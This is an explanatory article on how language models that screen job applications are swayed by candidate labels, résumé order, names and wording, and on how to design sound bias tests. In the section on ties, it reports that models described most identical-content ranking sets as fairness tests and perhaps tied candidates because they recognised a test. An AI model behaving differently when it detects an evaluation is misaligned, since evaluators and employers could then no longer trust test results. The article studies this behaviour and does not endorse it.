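# How candidate labels, names, order and wording change language models' hiring decisions

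## How language models screen and rank candidates

Employers use large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to continue a passage piece by piece, to sort job applications. Recruiting software gives the model a job posting and one or more résumés and prompts it for a summary, score, choice or ranking. The output determines who gets an interview or helps a person decide. It can also depend on details irrelevant to the job, such as the letter that labels an applicant in the prompt, the résumé's place in the list, the applicant's name and the line breaks.

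SHRM, the American professional body for human resources, surveyed HR staff in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Of the respondents, 39% worked in organisations that had adopted AI in HR, and 27% reported AI in recruiting. Among respondents at employers with at least 5,000 staff, 60% reported that their organisation had adopted AI in HR. The survey covered all kinds of AI, not only language models, and SHRM did not weight the answers to match the population of employers. SHRM (2026) lists résumé screening and candidate matching among the common uses in a recap of the findings.

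### From application to shortlist

A job posting for a backend software engineer might draw several thousand applications. Having a language model read every résumé would be slow and expensive, so many systems begin with embedding retrieval. An embedding model turns the posting and each résumé into long lists of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar content. Software then keeps the résumés closest to the posting. *ConFit v3* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this type built on data from a hiring company. Its embedding stage can order tens of thousands of documents with little computation, and it passes the top 20 résumés to a language model. Embeddings give recruiters little control because recruiters can't specify that one criterion matters more than another, and they don't show why one applicant ranks above the next. Layout and wording can already change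 the numbers at this stage.

If our applicant passes the earlier screening, a language model may summarize the résumé and score it. *Agentic AI for Human Resources*, a 2026 demonstration paper, presents a system that takes in job descriptions, CVs, interview transcripts and feedback from HR staff. The system writes a rubric for the role, assesses each candidate against it and produces a report. If a later stage uses only the summary, information left out of the summary can't affect that stage's result.

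The model then compares the remaining candidates with one another. The résumés in the data of Yu and colleagues average 1,238 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so 20 of them come to nearly 25,000. That was too long for their purposes, so they had the model rank a few at a time in a sliding window that starts at the bottom of the list and moves up. Suppose the window holds four résumés and moves up two places at each step. The model first orders places 17 to 20, which puts the best two of those résumés in places 17 and 18. It then orders places 15 to 18, where those two start in the last two positions, and continues in this way to the top. The applicants who rank highest in one window therefore start the next near the end of the prompt. One pass often failed to move the best candidates to the top of the list. A second pass raised the share of suitable résumés that reached the top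 ten from 64.7% to 67.1%.

The last stage is meant to be human review. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) set out a reference design in which the employer specifies which outputs a person must verify, who may correct an assessment, and whether a person or an automatic rule decides if an applicant moves on. Employers may exercise less oversight in practice. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the United Kingdom, gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for *Recruitment rewired*. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes the ICO's key finding that many employers who automate recruitment are probably relying on "solely automated decisions" for part of the process, without meaningful human involvement. The employers had volunteered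 to talk, so they may not be typical. Even when a person does review the results, someone who sees only the shortlist cannot reconsider candidates who were left off it. Reviewers can also be influenced by the model. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment by Wilson and colleagues (2025) in which a language model's biased recommendations altered reviewers' decisions.

### A prompt with three résumés

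At the comparison stage the model receives something like the following invented prompt, though with far longer résumés.

> Rank the candidates for this job from strongest to weakest. Answer with their letters only, separated by ">".
>
> JOB: Backend software engineer. Required: two years of backend work, SQL, automated testing. Preferred: Docker.
>
> CANDIDATE A: Ruth Lindqvist. Three years building booking systems in Go. Wrote the SQL for monthly reports. Added unit tests to each service.
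>
> CANDIDATE B: Marek Dunn. Three years on a warehouse system's back end in Java. Designed SQL tables and queries. Built the automated test suite.
>
> CANDIDATE C: Ines Carver. Three years of backend work on a ticketing site in Python. Wrote automated tests and the team's documentation.

Lindqvist and Dunn meet every requirement. Carver's résumé has no SQL.

The letters are identifiers, or labels, used in the prompt to refer to applicants. In a short multiple-choice quiz, a researcher can drop the letters and have the model repeat the text of the option it picks. Du and Liu (2026), in *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models*, point out that this is impractical in recruitment. The résumés in their hiring data average 1,214 tokens, and having a model copy one out to identify its choice would be needlessly expensive, so the model has to answer with a label.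 Applicants' names are short enough, but two applicants can share a name, and an employer may have deliberately removed the names.

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and the process repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. With logits z and temperature T, the probability of token i is

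p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If "A" is twice as likely as "B" at temperature 1, it is four times as likely at temperature 0.5 and only about 1.4 times as likely at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the likeliest token wins practically every time. A low temperature thus makes answers steadier without making them fairer: a slight edge for one letter, which at temperature 1 would win a little more than half the close calls, wins nearly all of them at zero. Some variation can remain even there, which is why Roy and colleagues sent each résumé to the model 20 times at temperature zero.

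### One at a time, in pairs or as a list

In the prompt above, the model ranks the whole list, which is called listwise evaluation. An employer can also have the model judge one résumé at a time (pointwise) or compare two (pairwise). *FAIRE* (Wen, Patil and colleagues, 2025) used both pointwise and listwise evaluation to look for racial bias. The models scored single résumés on five dimensions, such as relevance to the role, and separately ranked batches of five résumés.

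The table below shows the calculations for the three formats, assuming fifteen résumés of the length Du and Liu report and a job posting of 352 tokens. The ratings in the last column come from *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (Abdallah, Piryani and colleagues, 2025), which compared the formats for document search, not hiring.

| Format | Model calls | Input tokens | Sensitivity to input order |
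|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 15 | 23,490 | Low |
| Pairwise, each pair once | 105 | 291,900 | Medium |
| Listwise, one prompt | 1 | 18,562 | High |

Pointwise evaluation takes more computation than listwise because the model has to process the posting fifteen times. In one common version, the model answers "Yes" or "No" when asked whether the document fits, and the score is 1 + p(Yes) after a "Yes" and 1 − p(No) after a "No". An answer with probability 0.7 therefore scores 1.7 if it is "Yes" and 0.3 if it is "No". Because each prompt contains only one applicant, the model can't favour someone for being labelled "Candidate A" or listed first, although names and layout can still affect the score. The main weakness is calibration, because a 1.7 has to mean the same for every résumé, and *LLM Optimization Unlocks Real-Time Pairwise Reranking* (2025) reports that models struggle to produce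 such scores without further training.

Pairwise evaluation avoids that problem, since the model only has to pick the better of two résumés. Each résumé earns one point for a win and half a point for a tie, and the totals give the ranking. This method is good at fine distinctions but requires many comparisons, and twice as many if the employer runs every pair in both orders. Sorting methods can skip most of the pairs, but they rely on consistent results, and a model may prefer Lindqvist to Dunn, Dunn to Carver and Carver to Lindqvist.

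Listwise evaluation uses the fewest tokens and lets the model compare all the applicants with one another, but it is also the hardest method for the model. Du and Liu tested models on lists of fifteen résumés, each containing one that a recruiter had approved. A large commercial model ranked the approved résumé first in 68% of lists with listwise evaluation and 62% with pointwise scoring. A small open model did so in only 8% of lists with listwise evaluation, close to the roughly 7% expected by chance, and in 33% with pointwise scoring.

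### Two ways of reading a ranking

Given the three-résumé prompt, the model might write "A > B > C". Software can then extract the letters in order. Du and Liu call this method explicit recommendation. It works with any model, including those offered only as an online service, but the model may repeat a letter, omit one, or include one that matches no candidate.

The other method, implicit recommendation, ignores the written answer. Just before the model produces its first token, software looks up the probability of each label and divides it by the sum for all the labels:

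score(A) = P("A") / [P("A") + P("B") + P("C")].

If the probabilities are 0.12 for "A", 0.06 for "B" and 0.02 for "C", they add up to 0.20, and dividing each by that total gives scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The other 0.80 belongs to tokens that are not labels, such as the opening word of a sentence.

This is fast because the model computes one step instead of writing out the whole order. *FIRST* (2024) introduced a version for document search that sorts the labels by their logits, which gives the same order as sorting by normalised probabilities. It relies on the finding that a model about to name the top document already has an approximate ranking of the rest. This method is also why letters are so common as labels. Many models split a number such as 12 into more than one token, which would limit a numbered list to nine candidates, while the alphabet provides 26 single-token labels. *LLM-based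 Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) still starts from the same first-token scoring.

The software needs access to the probabilities, which Du and Liu consider feasible only for open models. They also warn, based on earlier work on multiple-choice questions, that the most likely first token often differs from the answer the model writes, for example when it begins with "I believe the answer is C".

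A preference for a letter changes these scores directly. Suppose the model gives "A" twice the probability that the résumé behind it would earn under a neutral label. Under neutral labels, the three probabilities would be 0.06, 0.06 and 0.02, and the scores would be 0.43, 0.43 and 0.14. Lindqvist and Dunn would tie, as their qualifications suggest they should. The doubling raises Lindqvist's score to 0.6 and lowers Dunn's to 0.3. If the two candidates swap letters but their résumés stay in the same positions, Dunn gets the 0.6. Carver's score also falls, from 0.14 to 0.10, because the scores must add up to one.

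The same preference may not show in a written ranking. Suppose Dunn's résumé is three times as strong as Lindqvist's, and the neutral probabilities are 0.04 for Lindqvist, 0.12 for Dunn and 0.02 for the third candidate. If the preference doubles Lindqvist's probability to 0.08, the model still writes "B" first at temperature zero. But Dunn's score drops from 0.67 to 0.55, which could matter if the employer applies a cut-off.

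### Surface features and merit

A surface feature is anything in the input that can change without changing the applicant's qualifications for the job. Line breaks are one example, since removing them from Dunn's résumé doesn't change how much SQL he knows. Labels, names, order, spelling and phrasing are also surface features.

Token bias is a model's preference for an identifier, such as the letter "A", regardless of which candidate has it or where it appears in the prompt. If Lindqvist and Dunn swap letters while their résumés stay in place, and the advantage moves with the letter "A", the model shows token bias. Position bias is a preference for a candidate because of where the résumé appears in the prompt. If Dunn keeps the letter "B" but ranks higher when his résumé moves to the top, the model shows position bias. In an ordinary prompt "A" also comes first, so a single ranking cannot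 separate the two biases. If a system adds résumés to the prompt in retrieval order, a preference for early résumés adds to the advantage those candidates already received from the embeddings.

A name effect is a change in a decision caused by replacing the applicant's name, whether or not the new name suggests a different group. Roy and colleagues put different Indian names on otherwise identical résumés. For one version of an IT résumé, a model gave "Pooja Nadar" 55 points out of 100 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78. The researchers chose this pair after seeing the scores, and across all the names they found no statistically significant link between surname category and score. Two names can therefore receive very different scores even when there is no significant average difference between the groups they suggest.

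Merit here means the qualifications that the posting asks for, both required and preferred. In the invented example, removing the SQL line from Dunn's résumé makes him a weaker candidate and adding Docker makes him a stronger one, so a model's score should change in both cases. In real hiring data, a rougher measure of merit is whether a recruiter accepted the applicant. Yu and colleagues inspected the examples that were hardest for their model and found that many contained résumés that looked stronger than the accepted one. Those résumés probably belonged to people who had never applied for the job.

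## Setting up a test: materials, decision format and random variation

Recruiters' past choices are an unreliable measure of merit, so researchers who test screening systems often write résumés whose relative strength they know in advance. They change one surface feature, send both versions to the model and compare its answers. What they can learn depends on where the résumés come from, how the candidates compare on merit, what changes between versions, what kind of answer the model has to give and how many times they ask for it.

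### Real or synthetic résumés

Real applications have the uneven detail and odd phrasing that a deployed system will have to process. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, obtained 1,373 applications for teaching jobs from a Texas school district through a public records request, and used the 801 that had both a résumé and a video interview. The actual applicants' scores couldn't separate bias from real differences between groups, so the researchers made eight copies of each application, one for each combination of four races and two genders, and changed only the name, the pronouns and similar signals. All eight copies describe the same career, so a gap in their average scores has to come from the changed signals. This method won't reveal whether a model reacts to some other detail that tends to go with an applicant's group.

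Real résumés also come without an agreed ranking, and a model may have seen public ones in training. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, avoided both problems by having language models write résumés for 186 job postings. Each base résumé met exactly the required qualifications. The researchers removed one to three of these to create a weaker candidate, or added one to three preferred qualifications to create a stronger one. However, synthetic résumés are easier to judge. When the researchers repeated the test with anonymised résumés from a Reddit forum, models picked the stronger candidate 9 percentage points less often on average. Results also depended on which model wrote the résumés. When the candidates differed by two qualifications, GPT-4o-mini picked the stronger one in 90% of pairs written by Gemini and 74% of pairs written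 by Claude.

Roy and colleagues built their materials in the same way for 14 jobs in India, in IT, law, healthcare operations, medicine and education. They chose three required qualifications to remove and three preferred ones to add, singly and in every combination. This produced seven weaker and seven stronger versions of each baseline résumé, or 210 résumés including the baselines. Experts in these fields then compared baselines with versions that differed by one qualification, and 79.6% of their 186 judgments matched the intended order. In the rest, the expert saw no difference or preferred the résumé designed to be weaker. When a model departs from the intended order over a single qualification, some experts may therefore agree with it.

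### Equal candidates or a known difference

When two candidates are equally qualified, any consistent preference must come from something other than merit. If the model has to choose one, each should win half the time. This is the most sensitive way to detect a small bias, because there is no difference in quality to offset it. For the same reason, the test reveals little about how often the bias would outweigh a clear difference in quality. Random variation also tends to be greatest when candidates are equally qualified. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, reports that the variation left at temperature zero occurs in the few items where two options are nearly tied.

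Pairs in which one candidate is known to be stronger show whether a model can evaluate candidates at all. Castleman and colleagues measure criterion validity, the share of these unequal pairs in which the model picks the stronger candidate, and discriminant validity, the share of equal pairs in which it declines to choose. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. On software jobs, Gemma 3 12B picked the stronger candidate in 96% of unequal pairs but declined to choose in only 37% of equal ones. Llama 3.3 70B declined in 96% of equal pairs, but it also declined so often in unequal pairs that it picked the stronger candidate in only 72% of them.

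A test for bias needs pairs of candidates who differ only in name and pairs who differ in qualifications, since a system that gave every applicant 70 points would pass any name test. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, audited eight AI platforms and found that several of the apparently unbiased ones failed to distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) guards against this with a positive control, which checks that the models respond to real differences in quality before a missing name effect is taken as evidence of fairness.

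Combining the two kinds of change gives a more practical measure. Suppose removing the SQL line from Dunn's résumé puts him behind Lindqvist, and moving the résumé to a better position in the prompt brings him level again. The move is then worth one required qualification, which an employer can understand more easily than a fraction of a standard deviation.

### Changing one feature and nothing else

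In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) created five differently presented résumés for each of 102 invented candidates. Because rewriting a résumé can add or remove facts, they used a rule-based check to discard any version that dropped a required fact or introduced a new skill, and 505 of the 510 versions passed. The model scored each résumé in a separate prompt before the researchers compared the scores, so the order of candidates couldn't affect them. Their best model scored the stronger candidate higher in 78.1% of pairs, but changed 29.6% of its pairwise decisions when only the presentation changed. Since a changed decision can correct an earlier error, Chen and Xiao report validity and stability separately.

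Assigning features to résumés unevenly can distort a test even when every résumé is sound. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found an apparent penalty of 0.32 points on a five-point scale for Black-associated names after they reworded the instructions. But they had paired each application with only some of the names, and the applications with Black-associated names were weaker to begin with, averaging 2.96 under the original wording against 3.39 for those with White-associated names. When the researchers compared the names on shared applications, the effect of the rewording shrank to 0.01 points. Full crossing prevents this problem by pairing every résumé with every name and, in a ranking, showing every name equally often in every position.

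### Which answer to ask for

Roy and colleagues tested four open-weight models (MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B) on their 210 résumés, using six decision formats. Four formats involve a single résumé: a pass/fail decision, a rating from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, and a rubric that marks each qualification as present, absent or unclear. The other two are a comparison of two résumés, run in both orders with ties allowed, and a ranking of four, run in all 24 orders.

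The table shows how often, across the 56 combinations of job and model, the average answer moved in the right direction when the qualifications changed.

| Change to the baseline résumé | Pass/fail | 1 to 5 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One required qualification removed | 32% | 70% | 86% |
| Three required qualifications removed | 54% | 84% | 98% |
| One preferred qualification added | 11% | 29% | 79% |
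| Three preferred qualifications added | 11% | 34% | 91% |

Scores from 0 to 100 detect the changes best and pass/fail decisions worst. The formats themselves explain some of this difference. A baseline résumé already meets every requirement, so if the model always shortlists it, an extra qualification can't raise its pass rate. On a fine scale, random variation alone would move the average in the right direction about half the time. The 98% is far above that level, and the advantage of the 0 to 100 scale is real, but the 32% and the 86% have different chance levels. The 0 to 100 scale also did worse in one case. When one required qualification was removed, DeepSeek's 1 to 5 rating fell in 13 of the 14 jobs and its 0 to 100 score in only 11.

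A model's score for an applicant can change without changing its decision. For the backend software engineer, MiniMax's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when three required qualifications were removed and rose to 81.2 when three preferred ones were added, but the model shortlisted all three versions every time. The same score can also mean different things from different models. The cut-off that best reproduced a model's own pass/fail decisions was 53 for MiniMax and 73 for DeepSeek, so a 60 corresponds to a pass from MiniMax and a rejection from DeepSeek. The rubric, which ought to show which qualifications affected the model's assessment, reliably reflected added qualifications, but it reflected removed ones only 26% of the time with MiniMax and 87% with DeepSeek. A tester should therefore use the same format as the employer and add a fine-grained score to detect shifts that a pass/fail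 decision hides.

Résumé order affected the models' choices in formats that show several résumés at once. All four models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, by 58% for Nemotron and 45% for DeepSeek. When the stronger résumé came first, those two models chose it less than half the time. Roy and colleagues conclude that the weaker résumé was then more likely to win, but that doesn't quite follow because the format allows ties. In lists of four, the strongest résumé did best in last place, and its chances fell as it moved towards the top.

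### Ties and disguised comparisons

Whether a model may rank candidates equally changes what a test can detect. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They wanted to know whether a result from Lukk (2026) on charitable aid would also hold in these fields. Lukk had reported that models favoured minority applicants when rating them individually but penalised some of them when ranking applicants side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran wrote twelve profiles per field and paired each with 40 names that signal race and gender, which made 480 versions per field. The models rated each version from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected it, and ranked versions in sets of four, with ties allowed.

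Some sets contained one résumé under four names, one for each race. The models declared a tie in every such set. They also declared a tie whenever the four copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties don't show special caution about race. When asked afterwards what the request had been for, the models described 89% of the sets with identical content as tests of fairness or bias. They may have tied the candidates because they recognised a test or because the texts were the same, and this design can't separate these explanations. Either way, the identical sets gave no estimate of a name effect.

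The ranking estimates came from disguised sets, in which the names appeared on four résumés of different quality, and each race appeared equally often at every quality level and in every position. The models never tied résumés in these sets and described only 2% of the sets as fairness tests. Vohra and Ravikiran deliberately chose not to run a version that forbade ties, reasoning that position is the only systematic basis for a forced ranking of identical applications. That is a good reason to allow ties when studying names, but it is a reason to forbid them when studying label and position bias, because a forced choice between equal candidates reveals such a preference. An employer with one interview slot also has to choose between equal candidates.

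None of the 36 planned comparisons (three fields, four groups, three formats) was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, Black-associated names received ratings 0.047 points higher than White-associated ones, about half the 0.090-point difference in the charity study. Being first in a disguised list improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions. That is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic difference in the rankings. The 95% interval for the difference between these two effects is −0.167 to 0.057, so the data don't establish that order mattered more than names. The benefit of being first is also the opposite of what Roy and colleagues found with other models and prompts.

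Finding no effect is informative only if the test could have detected one. To check this, Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings. Their analysis estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but its estimates for 0.10 and 0.05 were indistinguishable from zero. The original hiring rankings could reliably detect only differences of 0.25 positions or more, well above the largest ranking penalty in the charity study, 0.067. After seeing this first result, the researchers added 12,000 ranked applications. With the larger sample, they could rule out a hiring penalty for Black-associated names of 0.052 positions or more, and therefore one as large as the charity study's. A penalty of that size remains possible in lending and triage.

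### Identical input, different scores

Before attributing a change in score to a name or label, a tester has to know how much scores vary when the same CV is submitted repeatedly. The campaign group Privacy International measured this variation on two commercial recruitment platforms, Talenteria and Manatal, in January and February 2026, and published the results in July as *Humanless Resources?*. According to Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026), staff created ten identical listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist, and sent one unchanged CV to all ten listings for each role. Talenteria's scores ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10 for the legal officer and from 1.9 to 3.3 for the technologist. Manatal gave eight of the ten technologist applications the same score, 28%, but its scores for a CV written by ChatGPT included both 55% and 78%.

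The listings had numbers in their titles ("Legal Officer 1", "Legal Officer 2"), so the inputs may not have been identical. But Talenteria's scores also varied when all ten applications went to a single listing. Two of the ten identical legal officer applications scored below the rejection threshold of 6. The software left both unsorted instead of rejecting them, along with one that had scored 7. Talenteria (2026) conceded in its reply that some variability can occur, and added that human reviewers also weigh the same CV differently. It has since moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation to GPT-5 models, so the exact ranges describe an older product. Testing a finished product captures everything an applicant would face, including file conversion and hidden prompts, but it can't show which part causes the variation.

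Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove random variation. The main reason, according to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (quoted in a 2025 blog post by the software developer Simon Willison), is that the load on a server varies, and with it the number of requests the server processes together. Different batch sizes lead to slightly different rounding, which can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. How often the output changes depends on the model and the task. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's text differed in about a quarter of repeats at temperature zero, and Llama 3.1 8B's in under a tenth. A coarse rating hides much of this variation. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), a model inferred fans' ratings of an experience from their comments, and two runs agreed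 exactly 87% of the time and within one point 99.9% of the time. Because the rate varies, testers have to measure it by repeating some unchanged inputs in the system they are testing.

### How many decisions a test needs

Suppose a model has to choose between two equally qualified candidates, and the tester wants to know whether it picks "Candidate A" more than half the time. The standard measure of the distance between two proportions is Cohen's h:

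h = 2·arcsin(√p₁) − 2·arcsin(√p₂).

The arcsine is there because an observed share scatters more around 50% than around 5% or 95%. The transformation evens this out, so that a given h is about equally hard to detect anywhere on the scale. For a comparison with a fixed rate such as 50%, the number of independent decisions is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / h)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, so if the true rate is 50%, the test gives a false positive one time in twenty. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the test detects a real effect of the assumed size four times out of five.

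If the model picks "Candidate A" 52.3% of the time, the effect size h is 0.046 and the test needs about 3,700 decisions. At 63.5%, h is 0.273 and about 105 decisions are enough. The second effect is about six times as large but needs about one thirty-fifth as many decisions, because the required sample size falls with the square of h. A test with 100 decisions will therefore usually fail to detect a 52.3% preference, even though that preference would change the outcome of 23 in every 1,000 close decisions.

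The formula counts independent decisions, and repeated calls on the same résumés aren't independent. If a model prefers Lindqvist's résumé to Dunn's for some quirk of wording, it will tend to do so on all twenty calls, and the last nineteen add little about how it treats other candidates. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, put numbers on this. With N calls per item and a correlation ρ between calls on the same item, the effective number of independent calls is

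N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Seven open models each judged ten times whether an answer matched a reference. On the main set of items, the correlation between repeated judgments was 0.50 to 0.93, making ten calls equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

Hiring decisions may correlate more or less strongly than that, but the lower figure illustrates the effect. A tester who sends 185 pairs of résumés twenty times each has 3,700 decisions, which would be enough to detect the 52.3% preference if they were independent. With a correlation of 0.5, they provide only as much information as about 350 independent decisions, enough to detect a preference of about 57% but nothing much smaller. More calls per pair would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would provide only as much information as two independent decisions.

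Testing more résumés is a better use of the budget than repeating calls on the same ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through an example with yes/no answers and questions of evenly spread difficulty. Compared with one call per question, two calls cut the variance of the average by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of calls can cut it by more than two-thirds. If the software can read the model's token probabilities, one call gives the expected answer and repeats are unnecessary. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier answers, because that can make the average less precise. If an employer's system runs at temperature zero, it still needs to be tested at that setting.

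Comparisons within a pair also reduce the number of calls needed. If each pair appears once with Lindqvist as "A" and once with Dunn as "A", the model's preference for one of the résumés cancels out of the difference. The results can still cluster by job or by original application. Gaebler and colleagues calculated their margins of error by original application, and Chen and Xiao calculated theirs by occupation, across 17 occupations. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends, as a general rule, planning the sample around the independent units and disregarding the raw count of responses. Roy and colleagues' 16,800 evaluations (210 résumés, four models and 20 calls per résumé) cover 14 jobs, so the sample size for a claim about jobs in general is 14.

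### Many comparisons and the widest gap

At the 5% level, 36 independent tests of effects that don't exist have an 84% chance of producing at least one "significant" result. Corrections for multiple testing set a stricter threshold. Holm's method sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one exceeds its threshold. This limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it accepts. Vohra and Ravikiran used it for their 36 comparisons. In lending, Black-associated names received ratings 0.045 points higher, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.074. The p-value of roughly 0.002 would be a clear finding in a single test, but as the smallest of 36 it would have needed to be about 0.0014 or lower.

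Roy and colleagues applied Holm's method when testing whether a model gives three required qualifications equal weight. The weights differed significantly in 39 of the 56 combinations of job and model when models gave scores from 0 to 100, but in only 15 when they made pass/fail decisions. The study found no significant differences between Scheduled Caste and Scheduled Tribe surnames and other Indian surnames, but a parallel test with names common in the United States found significant group differences, all in Nemotron.

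No such correction covers the hand-picked pair with scores of 55 and 78. These two versions of the IT résumé, under "Pooja Nadar" and "Pooja Duraisamy", had both scored 85 before the researchers removed two required qualifications. The 80 named versions of each résumé form 3,160 pairs, and the researchers had several jobs and models to choose from. The highest and lowest of 80 random draws from a bell-shaped distribution are nearly five standard deviations apart on average. If a model's scores for one unchanged résumé varied with a standard deviation of just under 5 points, a 23-point gap between the highest and lowest of 80 scores would be typical even if names had no effect.

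Whether chance could explain the gap depends on how many calls lie behind each score, which Roy and colleagues don't report for the named versions. Chance easily explains it if each score comes from a single call. If each is an average of twenty calls, single calls would need a standard deviation of about 21 points to produce the gap, which makes chance a poor explanation. Manatal, a different system, also gave scores 23 points apart, 55% and 78%, for one unchanged CV. Roy and colleagues' other examples don't all favour the same group. For the same legal résumé, Nemotron gave "Sneha Yadav", a surname from the Scheduled group, 78 and "Sneha Jha" 55. Because the same two numbers recur, the results suggest that models tend to give certain scores and jump between them. If a model answered 78 nineteen times in twenty and 55 otherwise, 80 single calls would almost certainly include a 55.

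In Vohra and Ravikiran's data, leaving out any one of the 40 names shifted no main result by more than 0.02 standard deviations, so it's unlikely that any name helps on every résumé. A name could still help on one résumé and hurt on another. To check whether the gap between the two Poojas comes from their names, a tester would send both versions, say, 50 more times each, in mixed order, and exclude the scores that led to their selection. If the gap persists in the new scores, it is a name effect for that résumé and model. To judge the whole set of 80 names, the tester would send one version 80 times with the name unchanged and see how far apart the highest and lowest scores fall by chance.

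## Measuring the effect of the order in which candidates appear

When a model's decision changes after two résumés swap places, the change may be random. To isolate the effect of order, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, measure how often decisions change when the comparison is repeated with the order unchanged, and subtract that rate from the rate after a swap. If a model changes 12 of 100 decisions after a swap and 4 of 100 after an unchanged repeat, order accounts for 8. They had models compare written answers to questions, but the calculation works equally well for résumés.

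### Swapping two résumés or moving one through a list

With two candidates, the tester shows the pair in both orders. If Lindqvist wins both times, order didn't decide the result. If the first résumé wins both times, it did. Graded answers allow a finer measurement. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) converts each verdict to a number, from +2 for "first much better" through 0 for a tie to −2 for "second much better". A preference for Lindqvist moves with her résumé, so its sign flips when she moves to second place. A preference for first place keeps its sign. If v₁ is the verdict with Lindqvist first and v₂ the verdict with Dunn first, then

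preference for Lindqvist = (v₁ − v₂) / 2

preference for first place = (v₁ + v₂) / 2.

Suppose the model rates the first résumé slightly better (+1) when it is Lindqvist's and much better (+2) when it is Dunn's. The model's preference for Lindqvist is −0.5, so it leans towards Dunn, and its preference for first place is 1.5, three times as strong.

Researchers can test every possible order only when the list is short. Three candidates can appear in six orders, and *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) tested all six with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, finding that a candidate's chance of selection differed markedly from one order to another. Fifteen candidates can appear in about 1.3 trillion orders, so Du and Liu instead moved the résumé that a recruiter had approved through all fifteen places and kept the other fourteen in the same relative order. A small open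 model and a large commercial one both ranked the approved résumé differently depending on its place, and many models did best when it was near the beginning. Training the small model on recruitment data improved its rankings, but they still varied with the résumé's place. The résumé's letter also changed with its place, so token bias may have contributed to the differences.

Sometimes a tester has only past decisions, with each pair in one order. *DIAL* (2026) works out when such data can still separate merit from order. It gives each candidate a score s and adds a term b for being first. When candidate i comes before candidate j, the log-odds that i wins (the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing) are

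s(i) − s(j) + b.

Suppose the model is shown Lindqvist before Dunn, Dunn before Carver, and Carver before Lindqvist, often enough to estimate all three log-odds. Adding the log-odds cancels the candidates' scores and leaves 3b. But if Lindqvist always came first and Dunn and Carver were never compared, we couldn't tell whether she won because of her résumé or her position, however much data we had.

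### How the effect depends on the candidates' quality

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, tested how order effects change with candidate quality. They had GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B compare résumés for mechanical engineers, registered nurses, journalists and real estate agents. GPT-4o-mini wrote the résumés in four tiers (Best, Good, Mediocre and Weak). Each comparison paired two résumés from the same tier, and the model had to name the stronger candidate, so it couldn't declare a tie. Each résumé appeared under both names and in both positions. Each model made 768 comparisons between candidates of the same gender at each temperature setting.

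The table shows how often the first candidate won at temperature 1.

| Tier | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 100% | 63% | 82% |
| Good | 23% | 11% | 83% |
| Mediocre | 3% | 1% | 8% |
| Weak | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All three models favoured the first candidate when the résumés were among the best and the second when they were mediocre or weak. The models differed only in the résumé quality at which their preference switched. The researchers found a similar shift when they asked the models which of two colours was better for a child's room, a question with no names, genders or long documents to complicate it.

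Order also affected choices from lists of three. GPT-4o-mini picked the first candidate 90% of the time in the Best tier, but the middle candidate 82% to 92% of the time in the other three tiers. In the Weak tier, Claude 3 Haiku picked the last candidate 74% of the time and Llama did so 62% of the time. Yin and colleagues call the preference for the middle candidate "centrality bias" and know of no earlier report of it in people or models.

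The percentages are probably higher than they would be for an ordinary pool of applicants. Before the main test, the researchers dropped pairs in which one résumé consistently beat the other, which left pairs where order could affect the choice. They also chose the pairs separately for each model, so the columns of the table don't all describe the same résumés. This selection can explain the size of the effects, but not why their direction reverses between tiers.

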